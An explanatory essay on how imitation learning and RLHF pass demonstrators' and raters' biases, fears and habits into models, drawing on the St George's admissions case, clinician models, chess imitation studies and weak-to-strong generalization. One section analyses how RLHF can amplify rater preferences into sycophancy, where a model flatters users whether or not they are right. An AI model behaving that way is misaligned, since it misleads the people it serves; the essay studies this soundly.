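# Do AI models inherit the flaws of the particular people they imitate?

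## How do a few people come to shape a model, and which of their flaws matter?

Many AI systems learn by imitation. A developer records what people do, or asks them which of two answers they prefer, and then adjusts a model until its output fits the record. These people may be the staff of one office, a few dozen contractors or a single executive. The model picks up their skill and, at least sometimes, their mistakes.

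In an early case, Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a computer program in the 1970s to do the first sift of applications. He wanted to save work and remove inconsistencies in how the admissions staff did the job. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), Franglen analysed how the staff made their choices, wrote rules to reproduce them, and modified the rules until, by 1979, the program's output had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection.

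The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were then less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, which investigated breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act. In February 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. Collier (2020) reports in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that the program penalised applicants much more heavily for being "non Caucasian" than for being women.

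Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program had added no prejudice and had reproduced what the school's selectors were already doing. The correlation of 0.90 to 0.95 can't establish this alone. It leaves a tenth to a fifth of the variation in the panel's grades unexplained, enough for a penalty that denied 3% of applicants an interview to be larger or smaller than the panel's own. The better evidence is that Franglen built the program from the staff's actual choices. When Collier confronted him, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse". Collier took this as confirmation, though Franglen could have meant either the program or the people before it.

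The hope of removing inconsistency was reasonable. A fixed rule gives the same form the same score every time, which removes random error, meaning mistakes that vary from one occasion to the next and have no fixed direction. But the rule kept systematic error, meaning mistakes that go the same way whenever the same kind of case comes up. A quick comparison with neighbouring schools would not have shown St George's to be an outlier. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School.

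### Demonstrations

Franglen fitted his rules by hand. Developers now automate this, and the simplest method is behavioural cloning, in which they train a model to predict what a person did in each situation, then let it act on its predictions. The person whose actions or answers the model learns to reproduce is called a demonstrator. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), describes typical training data as a list of pairs, each with a situation *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it. The model has to use these pairs to approximate the demonstrator's policy, π(*a* | *s*), which is the probability of each action given the situation.

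The quantity that training makes as small as possible, the loss, is an average over the *N* recorded pairs:

Loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log π(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*)

The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. A model's loss is therefore small for an action it gave a high probability and large for one it gave a probability near 0. Suppose an admissions panel rejects a certain type of application seven times in ten. A model that gives rejection a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on these cases (with natural logarithms). A model that gives it 0.95 has an average loss of 0.93, because it gives acceptance a probability of only 0.05, and the panel accepts three times in ten. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives rejection a probability of exactly 0.7, the panel's own rate.

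The formula doesn't account for whether the panel was right to reject. Even if the panel based its seven rejections on surnames, the formula's best answer is still 0.7. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that an imitation learner is generally not meant to outperform its demonstrator, and that flawed demonstrators can put bias or errors into the dataset, which the learner may repeat, particularly in unusual cases. Some newer methods try to correct for this by adjusting how much influence the demonstrator has during training.

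Language models fit the same scheme. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a developer minimises this loss over a vast amount of text written by a great many people. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often of answers that contractors were hired to write. A small group has a large influence at this stage because a few dozen people supply the examples of how the model should behave when someone asks it a question, even though most of what it can do comes from the pretraining text.

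### Ratings

A person can also shape a model by judging its answers instead of showing it what to do. Raters (many papers call them annotators) score or compare a model's answers, and developers use the results in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form of this procedure. Raters rank several answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one person has ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores any possible answer, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

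Getting from "this one is better" to a numerical score takes an assumption about how preferences relate to scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The probability of preferring A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training starts from the raters' choices and uses the formula to look for the rewards that make those choices most probable, again by minimising the average negative logarithm of the probabilities.

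If raters pick the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 73 times in 100, the reward model learns to score confidence about one point higher, but not why the raters preferred it. The last stage of RLHF then trains the language model to get higher scores, so a mild preference among the raters can become a strong habit in the model unless the developer limits this effect.

How a developer combines the votes of raters who disagree also matters. Suppose five raters split three to two on every comparison of a certain kind. If the developer passes on all five votes, the formula yields a modest gap of about 0.4 points. If the developer passes on only the majority verdict, the data lose the two dissenting votes, every comparison favors the same side, and the fitted gap keeps growing until something else in training stops it. Coyne treats this choice as a matter of principle as much as engineering,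 because what a developer should do with dissent depends on why the raters were consulted.

### Copies of one person

A digital twin is a model set up to answer or act as one real person would. Developers make one by prompting or fine-tuning a model. With prompting, they put the person's writings, or a description of the person, into the text the model reads before it answers, and leave the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. With fine-tuning, they train the model further on the person's own words, usually with the cloning loss above. This changes the weights. Either way, most of the model comes from other people, so an odd answer from a twin may come from the person it imitates, from pretraining, or from the preferences of whoever rated the underlying model.

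In 2026 such doubles became fashionable among executives. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, gave a Claude-based agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, and opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). He suggests that staff talk to it before bringing something to him. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky sends people who want advice to a "Lennybot" that holds about 100 conversations a day. Meta began work on an animated Mark Zuckerberg for its employees, and Zuckerberg himself helped train and test it on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy. The project was at an early stage in April, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026).

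*Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, a service that also gives job seekers AI doubles. It comes from Ashutosh Garg, the head of the recruitment-software company Eightfold AI. Candidates upload a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and work samples, and a recruiter can then question the resulting twin about, for example, a career gap. Garg imagines recruiters sending their own AI agents to ask the questions, so the first screening of applicants would be a conversation between two models.

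How accurately a twin reproduces its owner has to be tested, but the choice of material limits what it could reproduce. Podcast interviews and work samples show people at their most careful. An executive's published essays will show little sign that he loses his temper in meetings or puts off hard decisions.

### How few people, and what companies record now

The best-known count comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the model's answers. That figure is no guide to the size of today's workforce, because data labelling has become a large industry. In 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of one supplier, Scale AI. But even in a large workforce, only a few people may work on any given skill or subject.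 Coyne lists the number of raters and the qualifications they need among the decisions every developer has to make, and finds that technical reports often justify such decisions only partly or not at all.

Developers have also started to look for demonstrators among people doing their ordinary jobs. In January 2026, according to press reports, OpenAI was asking contractors, through the data firm Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing anything confidential. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), drawing on a Reuters report from April, describes software on Meta's US employees' work computers that captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots within a set list of work apps and websites. Meta said its models struggled with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard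 shortcuts and needed real examples of people using them. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a broader long-term aim of building agents that "primarily do the work" under employees' direction.

Employees at first could not opt out of the programme, which Meta calls the Model Capability Initiative, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against it. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. An engineer then discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta halted the programme. Washenko (2026) reported the halt on June 22 in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the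 programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data. The episode is good evidence of what a large developer wants to record, but it doesn't yet show what a model learns from those recordings.

Unlike an executive's collected essays or a finished spreadsheet, recordings of this kind show how a person worked. A log of keystrokes and clicks includes the wrong menus they opened, their needless double-checks and the old workarounds they never dropped. If models pick up small habits at all, they would learn them from this sort of data.

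### Bias, fear and strategic habit

The flaws that a demonstrator or rater might pass on fall roughly into three kinds. A bias is a consistent lean in someone's judgement, as when the St George's panel gave lower marks to applicants with non-European names. A fear is a tendency to avoid something or react to it more strongly than the danger warrants, as when a driver who was once in a crash brakes hard every time a lorry draws level. A strategic habit is a regular way of getting a result from other people or a scoring system, such as a negotiator always claiming to have a better offer elsewhere.

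The boundaries are not sharp, and training data blur them further. A recording of the nervous driver contains the braking but not the dread, and a model could learn to brake in the same places without feeling anything like fear. No one can tell from the recording alone whether the driver brakes out of fright or because an instructor once insisted on it. For many purposes this does not matter, because the braking causes the same problem for the car behind either way. It matters more when a developer wants to know what the model will do in a situation the recordings do not cover.

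Whether a trait is a flaw also depends on the standard used to judge it. Bluffing, for example, is a skill in poker but a fault in customer service. At St George's the standard was clear, because the law forbade what the panel was doing. With raters it is often unclear, and Coyne's paper helps by distinguishing three jobs that a rater might be doing.

When a rater marks a joke about religion as harmful, whether the mark is a mistake depends on the rater's job. If the job is to apply the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, the mark is a mistake whenever the designers would have allowed the joke, and they can overrule it. If the job is to provide evidence, the mark can be wrong about the facts or about what the community finds offensive, but the designers have a reason to take it seriously even when they disagree. If raters have the authority to decide how the model should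 behave, like a small legislature, there may be no correct answer for them to miss, and an unusual opinion is one vote among others.

Coyne thinks raters can have such authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. InstructGPT's contractors do not fit that description. OpenAI selected them partly for their agreement with its researchers' own labels, which suits people whose job is to extend the researchers' judgement. How a developer should interpret disagreement also depends on the raters' job. If they are all meant to apply one company policy or judge a matter of fact, low agreement is a warning sign. If they are meant to represent a population whose members disagree, low agreement is expected, and a developer who trains it away as noise removes a difference of opinion.

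## When do a person's mistakes survive training, and when do they cancel out?

Nine years before Franglen finished the St George's program, a psychologist measured how much a copy of a person gains from being consistent and how much it still loses by repeating the person's systematic errors.

### A formula fitted to one judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, they seemed from their 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that clinician's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only after fitting the formulas, to check whether the clinician or the formula had done better.

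The formula was more accurate than the clinician in 25 of the 29 cases. The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the real diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

It may seem odd that a copy of a person can beat the person without any new information. Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness or illness can lead him to rate the same profile differently on different occasions, while a weighted sum always gives the same answer. An equation from earlier research on judgement shows what this does and doesn't fix. Slightly simplified, it is

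Formula's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ

Clinician's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + a small extra term

*R*ₑ (0.46) is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum, fitted to the real diagnoses. *G* (0.68) is the correlation between the clinician's formula and that weighted sum. *R*ₛ (0.77) measures how closely the clinician's ratings followed the clinician's formula. The extra term, about 0.04, covers any skill at reading combinations of scores that a weighted sum can't express.

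Replacing the clinician with the formula sets *R*ₛ to 1 and removes the extra term, for a net gain in accuracy of about 0.03. *G* stays the same, because the formula still puts too much weight on any meaningless score that the clinician overweighted. With the right weights, accuracy would have been 0.46, so the wrong weights lowered it by about 0.15, five times what the formulas gained by being consistent. The least accurate clinician had a correlation of 0.14, and that clinician's formula reached only 0.16.

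The extra term sometimes matters too, because a copy that is too simple can lose some of a person's skill along with their inconsistency. In one of the seven groups of patients, the clinicians averaged 0.20 and their formulas only 0.13.

Goldberg also averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. The average reached 0.35, better than the typical formula, because averaging cancels the clinicians' individual quirks as well as their day-to-day inconsistency. It was still well short of 0.46, since averaging can't cancel mistakes the clinicians share. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in a 1965 book that judges may have "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information", and that a simulation of them will then weight that information wrongly too.

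### Why a model can beat everyone it learned from

Behavioural cloning on many people's records is also a kind of pooling. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when it produces a model that outperforms every one of its demonstrators, which is what the title means.

Suppose there are *k* demonstrators, and that in situation *x* demonstrator *i* takes action *y* with probability *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*). If they all contribute equally, a model with unlimited data and capacity learns their average:

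*f̄*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*)

Let *R*(*f*) be the average reward, such as the average chance of winning, from acting according to *f*. Proposition 1 is that *R*(*f̄*) ≤ max *R*(*fᵢ*). If the model picks actions in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, at least one demonstrator does as well or better, because *R*(*f̄*) is the mean of the demonstrators' rewards and a mean can't be larger than the largest number in it. Such a model plays as if each move came from a demonstrator drawn at random.

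The result changes with temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely predictions. A temperature of τ normally replaces each probability *q* with one proportional to *q*^(1/τ). At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ approaches 0 the model approaches *f*_max, which always takes the most likely action. By Proposition 2, *f*_max beats the best demonstrator, *R*(*f*_max) > max *R*(*fᵢ*), if and only if there is some temperature below which the model always does. Taking the most likely action amounts to a vote among the demonstrators, so the model can beat them all at low temperature exactly when the vote can.

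Proposition 3 applies this to a single demonstrator who knows the best action but picks at random a fraction ρ of the time:

*f*_ρ(*y* | *x*) = ρ/|*Y*| + (1 − ρ) × *f*\*(*y* | *x*)

where |*Y*| is the number of possible actions and *f*\* always chooses a best one. With four options, one of them best, and ρ = 0.5, the demonstrator takes the best option 62.5% of the time and each of the others 12.5%. The best option is always the likeliest, so a low-temperature copy outperforms the original. This is Goldberg's result in its most favourable form, because the proposition assumes a demonstrator with no systematic errors at all.

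Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

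At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their demonstrators only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits a simple account in which weak players lose by blundering at critical moments in otherwise reasonable play, and different players blunder in different ways, so the vote avoids most of the blunders.

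The 1500 model did not exceed its teachers, which the researchers attribute to less diverse data. In common positions, players in the 1500 dataset chose from a narrower range of moves than players in the 1300 dataset, who in turn chose from a narrower range than players in the 1000 dataset. A player rated 1000 may be something like a 1500 player with added noise, but noise isn't the only difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player, who also understands things the weaker player doesn't.

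This is plausible, but three models are not much evidence. The measure of diversity also leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat. A limit on the model itself would produce the same pattern. If a small model playing without a board can't get much past 1500, it will beat a cap of 1000 or 1300 but not one of 1500. Training a larger model on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

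### When everyone makes the same mistake

The vote works only if the demonstrators' errors are uncorrelated, a condition that Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of fictional people, places and jobs, and simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had a random false belief about each of the rest. Then they fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on text by 100 of these experts. When the model gave its most likely answer, it got more than 80% of the facts right. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so no wrong answer got many votes.

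Real people rarely spread their errors evenly. As Abreu and colleagues put it, "nonexperts often share their misconceptions about a topic". If demonstrators choosing among four options are right 60% of the time and spread their errors evenly, they choose each wrong option about 13% of the time, and a model that picks their most common choice is always right. If instead 60% of the demonstrators habitually choose the same wrong option and the other 40% choose correctly, the same model is always wrong.

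| What the demonstrators do | Model is right at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | Picking only the likeliest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% choose correctly, errors scattered | 60% | 87% | 100% |
| 60% share one wrong habit, 40% choose correctly | 40% | 31% | 0% |

So the setting that removes random error makes a shared flaw worse. This can happen even when most demonstrators don't have the flaw. If 35% of them make the same wrong choice, 30% choose correctly and the rest split between the other two options, the model will make that wrong choice every time.

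When a model learns from only one person, no one else's choices offset her consistent mistakes. If she takes the wrong option six times in ten in a certain kind of case, a copy that picks her most likely choice will take it every time. The same copy will leave out mistakes she makes only occasionally. This is one reason to be interested in models that imitate individual chess players. Learning from a larger group protects against one person's habits, but not against habits that its members learned from the same textbook or training session.

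Abreu and colleagues also found that a model can do well despite correlated errors if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers comment on law more than other people do, so the correct answer to a legal question can be common in the data even if most people would get it wrong. In one simulation, each expert knew only 1% of the facts, but the model was almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects. This is more promising for pretraining, where authors choose their topics, than for training on labels from a small group of contractors, who label whatever they are given.

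In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared a model's own labeling errors with random errors at the same rate. They used BiomedCLIP, an existing medical model, to label 50,000 images of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or not, and 27% of its labels were wrong. They trained a smaller model on these labels plus a few from experts, and another on correct labels, 27% of which they had flipped at random. They then measured how often each trained model scored a random cancerous image above a random healthy one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The model trained with random errors reached 94–96%, while the one trained with BiomedCLIP's errors reached 84–85%, about the same as BiomedCLIP itself.

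Adding more of the flawed labels did not help. A model trained on only 100 expert labels reached 87%, and adding all 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels lowered that to 85%. The gap between random and systematic errors was usually even larger on photographs of skin lesions, though those labels also lacked the detail to tell eight diagnoses apart.

The result reversed on chest X-rays, where training on BiomedCLIP's errors gave scores of 62–63%, compared with 58–60% for random errors. Most of the conditions were rare, so flipping 28% of the labels at random created more false cases than real ones. Random errors cancel only over enough examples, and 5,000 labels were probably too few for rare conditions. The labeller in all these tests was a model, not a person, but the comparison depends more on the pattern of errors than on who made them.

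A person's errors can also match those of the model being trained. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that improve themselves during use, notes that wrong labels reinforce a model's existing mistakes when both occur on the same cases, whereas errors unrelated to the input mostly don't change the best solution. A language model may already repeat popular misconceptions from its pretraining text, and a contractor who shares them will make them harder to remove.

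### How ratings turn a slight preference into a habit

RLHF can exaggerate a shared flaw too. In its standard form, the developer looks for the model that earns the highest average reward minus a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the model as it was before this stage. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution has a known form:

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

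Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the original model gives each of two answers half the time, and the answers are equally good except that one flatters the user. If raters prefer the flattering one 55% of the time, the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With β = 0.1, the odds of the flattering answer are multiplied by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, so the trained model gives it 88% of the time.

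| Raters prefer the flattering answer | Model gives it when β = 1 | Model gives it when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' preference exactly. At β = 0.1 the model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the tenth power. In this example β affects the raters' preferences the way temperature affects the demonstrators' choices, and at low values the model almost always gives the more popular answer.

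The calculation is idealised. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyses this process mathematically for sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), leaves out the noise in finite data and the limits of the model's capacity. The example above also assumes that training reaches the best solution, though developers may stop well before it, and that the two answers differ only in flattery. Real answers differ in many ways. If flattering answers are also less accurate, for instance, and raters penalise the inaccuracy more than they reward the flattery, training will reduce flattery. We therefore need experiments to find out whether real assistants flatter their users.

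Checking whether raters agree with each other finds careless raters, but it can miss a flaw that raters have in common. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters often work under the same conditions, which may push their judgements in the same direction, and that the usual agreement checks would not remove this bias.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the general point with a little algebra. Write the true value as *f* and rater *j*'s score as *gⱼ* = *f* + *eⱼ*, where *eⱼ* is the rater's error. For any number *h*, it is also true that

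*gⱼ* = (*f* + *h*) + (*eⱼ* − *h*)

If five raters all score flattering answers two points too high, their scores are identical to those that unbiased raters would give if flattering answers deserved two more points. Comparing the raters' scores shows only how their errors differ, so the developer needs some correct scores from another source to find the error they share.

### Does a strong model copy a weaker teacher?

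A pretrained model may already be able to give better answers than the people who correct it. If so, training on their flawed answers might bring out its own ability instead of teaching it their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using small models in place of people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, called the student, on those labels, errors included.

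They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. If the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large one would get 90% after training on correct answers, a student that gets 75% has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, as a reward model does, students typically recovered only about a tenth. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later found the same general effect with open models on 21 language datasets.

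The students must have copied some of their supervisor's mistakes, because they agreed with it more often than it was right. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training, then fell as the student began to fit the supervisor's errors. But larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers, since larger models have more capacity to imitate.

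Burns and colleagues then changed the type of error while keeping the number of errors the same. The student became far more accurate than its labels when they flipped labels at random, but barely improved on the supervisor when it could easily reproduce the supervisor's rule. In the most extreme version, every question included a sentence stating the supervisor's answer. The students recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. So a strong student copies the errors it can predict, and it can predict systematic errors much better than random ones.

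Researchers still disagree about why students improve on their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work: the student has more capacity than the teacher, the developer restricts how closely the student can fit the labels, or training stops before the student has absorbed all the errors. The paper studies a student and teacher of the same type, with training run to completion, and finds that the number of examples the teacher labels plays a role. In several of these accounts, something prevents the student from fitting the teacher perfectly. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data and no such restriction, simple training on the labels should produce a perfect imitation of the teacher, including its mistakes.

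Li and Cai give the most exact recent account, for students simple enough to analyse completely. In their main case, the student's average squared error after learning from one supervisor is

Student's error = *A* + ‖*Pe*‖²

*A* is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, *e* is the supervisor's error, and *P* keeps only the part of *e* that the student can represent. The student inherits that part in full and none of the rest. In one of the paper's examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another, depending only on whether the supervisors' largest errors are of a kind the student can represent. A supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict how good its student will be.

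If the program at St George's had received only exam grades, it could not have penalized foreign surnames, except to the extent that grades and surnames were related. A modern language model receives much more information and can represent almost any rule that a person might follow, so this kind of limit offers little protection against copying a person's mistakes.

Choosing the labels more carefully may help more. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that a student model trained only on labels that passed a filter for trustworthiness did as well as one trained on the true answers, and sometimes better, in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Developers can check the answers to these tasks. Such a filter is harder to build for preferences, where the raters' shared taste may be the only standard available.

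Human errors may also be more likely to survive training than the errors in the 2023 experiments. Burns and colleagues warn that their students were rather bad at imitating small models, while future models may be very good at imitating people. Pretraining already trains models extensively to imitate people, including their common mistakes. Human supervisors' errors are therefore probably more like those in the test that put the supervisor's answer in the question than those in the test with random flips.

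## Do models trained on recorded actions repeat the mistakes of the people recorded?

Chess provides the clearest test, because websites keep tens of thousands of games by a single amateur and engines far stronger than any human can grade every move. Researchers can pick out a player's mistakes and check whether a model of that player predicts them. Evidence from robots and cars is harder to interpret, partly because behavioural cloning produces some errors that the demonstrator never made.

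### A separate model for each of 400 chess players

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, started from Maia, a family of nine models that each predict the moves of a typical player at a given rating. They chose 400 amateurs on Lichess with at least 20,000 games each and fine-tuned a separate copy of Maia for each player on 80% of that player's games. They tested each model on positions from games it had not trained on, counting how often its top prediction matched the player's move. They ignored the first five moves by each side because players repeat their openings so often that a model can memorise them.

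On average, the personal models predicted the player's move 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best general Maia model. Tests on groups of players with shorter records showed how much data that improvement requires.

| Games by the player | Best general model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
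| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, personal training made the predictions worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect that the model fitted accidents of a small sample.

Personal models can identify players almost perfectly, even though the best of them mispredict about four moves in ten. Given 100 games by an unnamed player, the researchers ran all 400 models on them and named the player whose model predicted the most moves. They were right 98.3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing. A small advantage in accuracy is enough because it adds up. Over 3,000 moves, a model that is right 55% of the time predicts about 1,650 correctly and one that is right 50% of the time predicts about 1,500, while luck typically shifts either total by only about 27.

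Openings account for part of the result. Identification accuracy fell to about 95% without the first five moves by each side, and to 55% without the first 15.

### The test on mistakes alone

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then repeated the identification using only blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%. This definition is broad and covers roughly 35% of all moves. Identification accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9%.

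Each personal model must have learned something about its own player's mistakes. If the models had learned each player's good ideas but only the average player's errors, all 400 would have done about equally well on a set of nothing but errors, and choosing the best one would have been little better than guessing. The models must also have learned more than how often or how badly each player erred, because a simpler program that looked only at how much each move worsened the player's position never identified more than 1.4% of the players. The players differed in which wrong moves they chose and in which positions.

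The researchers suggest that mistakes are the most revealing moves. The rise is only two or three players in 400, which is too small to support that. It is clearer that discarding every good move did no harm.

Two things limit the result. The 98.3% figure includes openings, so the blunder test probably did too. A dubious opening that someone plays every week is a systematic error, but it is easier to copy than the way a player misjudges an unfamiliar endgame. The models also predicted bad moves less reliably than good ones, as one would expect if some blunders are habits and others are accidents that training can't make predictable.

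### From thousands of games to twenty

The original method needed 5,000 recorded games from a player, which few people have. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) cut the requirement to 20. The researchers first trained a single model on many prolific players of all levels, representing each player with a separate list of numbers called an embedding. For a new player, another network finds the prolific players with the most similar style and blends their embeddings into a starting point. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only that embedding. With 20 games, accuracy rose from a baseline of 51.4% to 53.2%, and the researchers could identify the right player out of 1,100 in 89% of cases.

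In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) represented 47,864 chess players in one model, each by a list of 256 numbers that sets how strongly the model uses various shared components. The method identified 94.4% of players from 100 games. It also identified 86.7% of 2,000 players of Rocket League, a video game of football played with cars, so chess is not the only game in which people have recognizable habits.

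Someone who has played 20 games has not yet shown most of their weaknesses, so these methods fill the gaps from similar players. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the blend of similar players already predicted moves correctly 51.7% of the time before the final training. A model made this way could make a mistake that the person it imitates never makes, because a similar player does. Identifying someone from all their moves doesn't reveal whether this has happened, so the 2022 blunder test is better evidence about inherited flaws than these larger studies.

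Personal models improve predictions less for top chess players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not get the same gains when they modeled grandmasters. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found that among players rated 2500 or more, adding the player's identity lowered the prediction loss by only about 0.4% once the model had the player's rating and an engine's analysis. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), who built models of ten grandmasters in *Mixture of Masters*, say that elite players' styles largely overlap. Strong players often find the same good move, which leaves a personal model less to learn. This fits the idea that much of what distinguishes one amateur from another is their mistakes, although these studies use different measures and can't be compared directly.

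### Mistakes with a hidden cause

Chess players make more mistakes when they are short of time. Most models of human play receive the position and the players' ratings but not the clock, and the Maia models train only on positions from before a player first drops below 30 seconds. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) measured how leaving out the clock affects the errors a model copies. They trained two nearly identical models on 1.8 billion positions from Lichess. One received both players' remaining time, the game's time limits and the pace of recent moves, while the other received blanks in place of this information.

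The comparison used positions in which a player had less than 5% of the starting time left. Each model chose its moves at a temperature of 1.

| Who chose the move | Share of positions with a blunder |
|---|---|
| The people who played the games | 11.6% |
| Model with the clock | 11.4% |
| Model without the clock | 9.5% |
| Model with the clock, given false readings showing ample time | 9.0% |

The last line uses the same positions and model weights as the second, so the false readings alone eliminated about a fifth of the blunders. The model had learned that people make mistakes when they are in a hurry, and it made those mistakes only when its inputs indicated a hurry.

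When players had plenty of time, the model without the clock had the opposite fault and played slightly worse than they did. It had learned an average of calm and hurried play and used it regardless of how much time was left. A model whose training data omits the cause of an error may therefore make the error too rarely in the situations that provoke it and too often elsewhere. If an office worker makes slips late in the day and the recording leaves out the time, a model trained on it could spread those slips over the whole day.

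Dziwniel and Lu modelled groups of players at each rating, not individuals, and the blunder rates come from one full training run of each model. The clock is not the only missing cause. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) found that adding the last 20 moves to a model that received only the position raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the game format and clock raised it by a further 2.4. He argues that a player who has just blundered thinks differently from one who is slowly gaining an advantage. Recent moves could also help simply because they show which plan a player is already following.

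### Predicting a move is not the same as playing a game

The usual score in this field is move accuracy, the share of a player's moves that a model predicts, and a model can score higher on it by leaving out the player's mistakes. Suppose that in a certain kind of position a player finds the right move 60% of the time and makes the same blunder the other 40%. A model that always predicts the right move matches the player 60% of the time. A perfect copy also blunders 40% of the time, but not always on the same occasions as the player, so it matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

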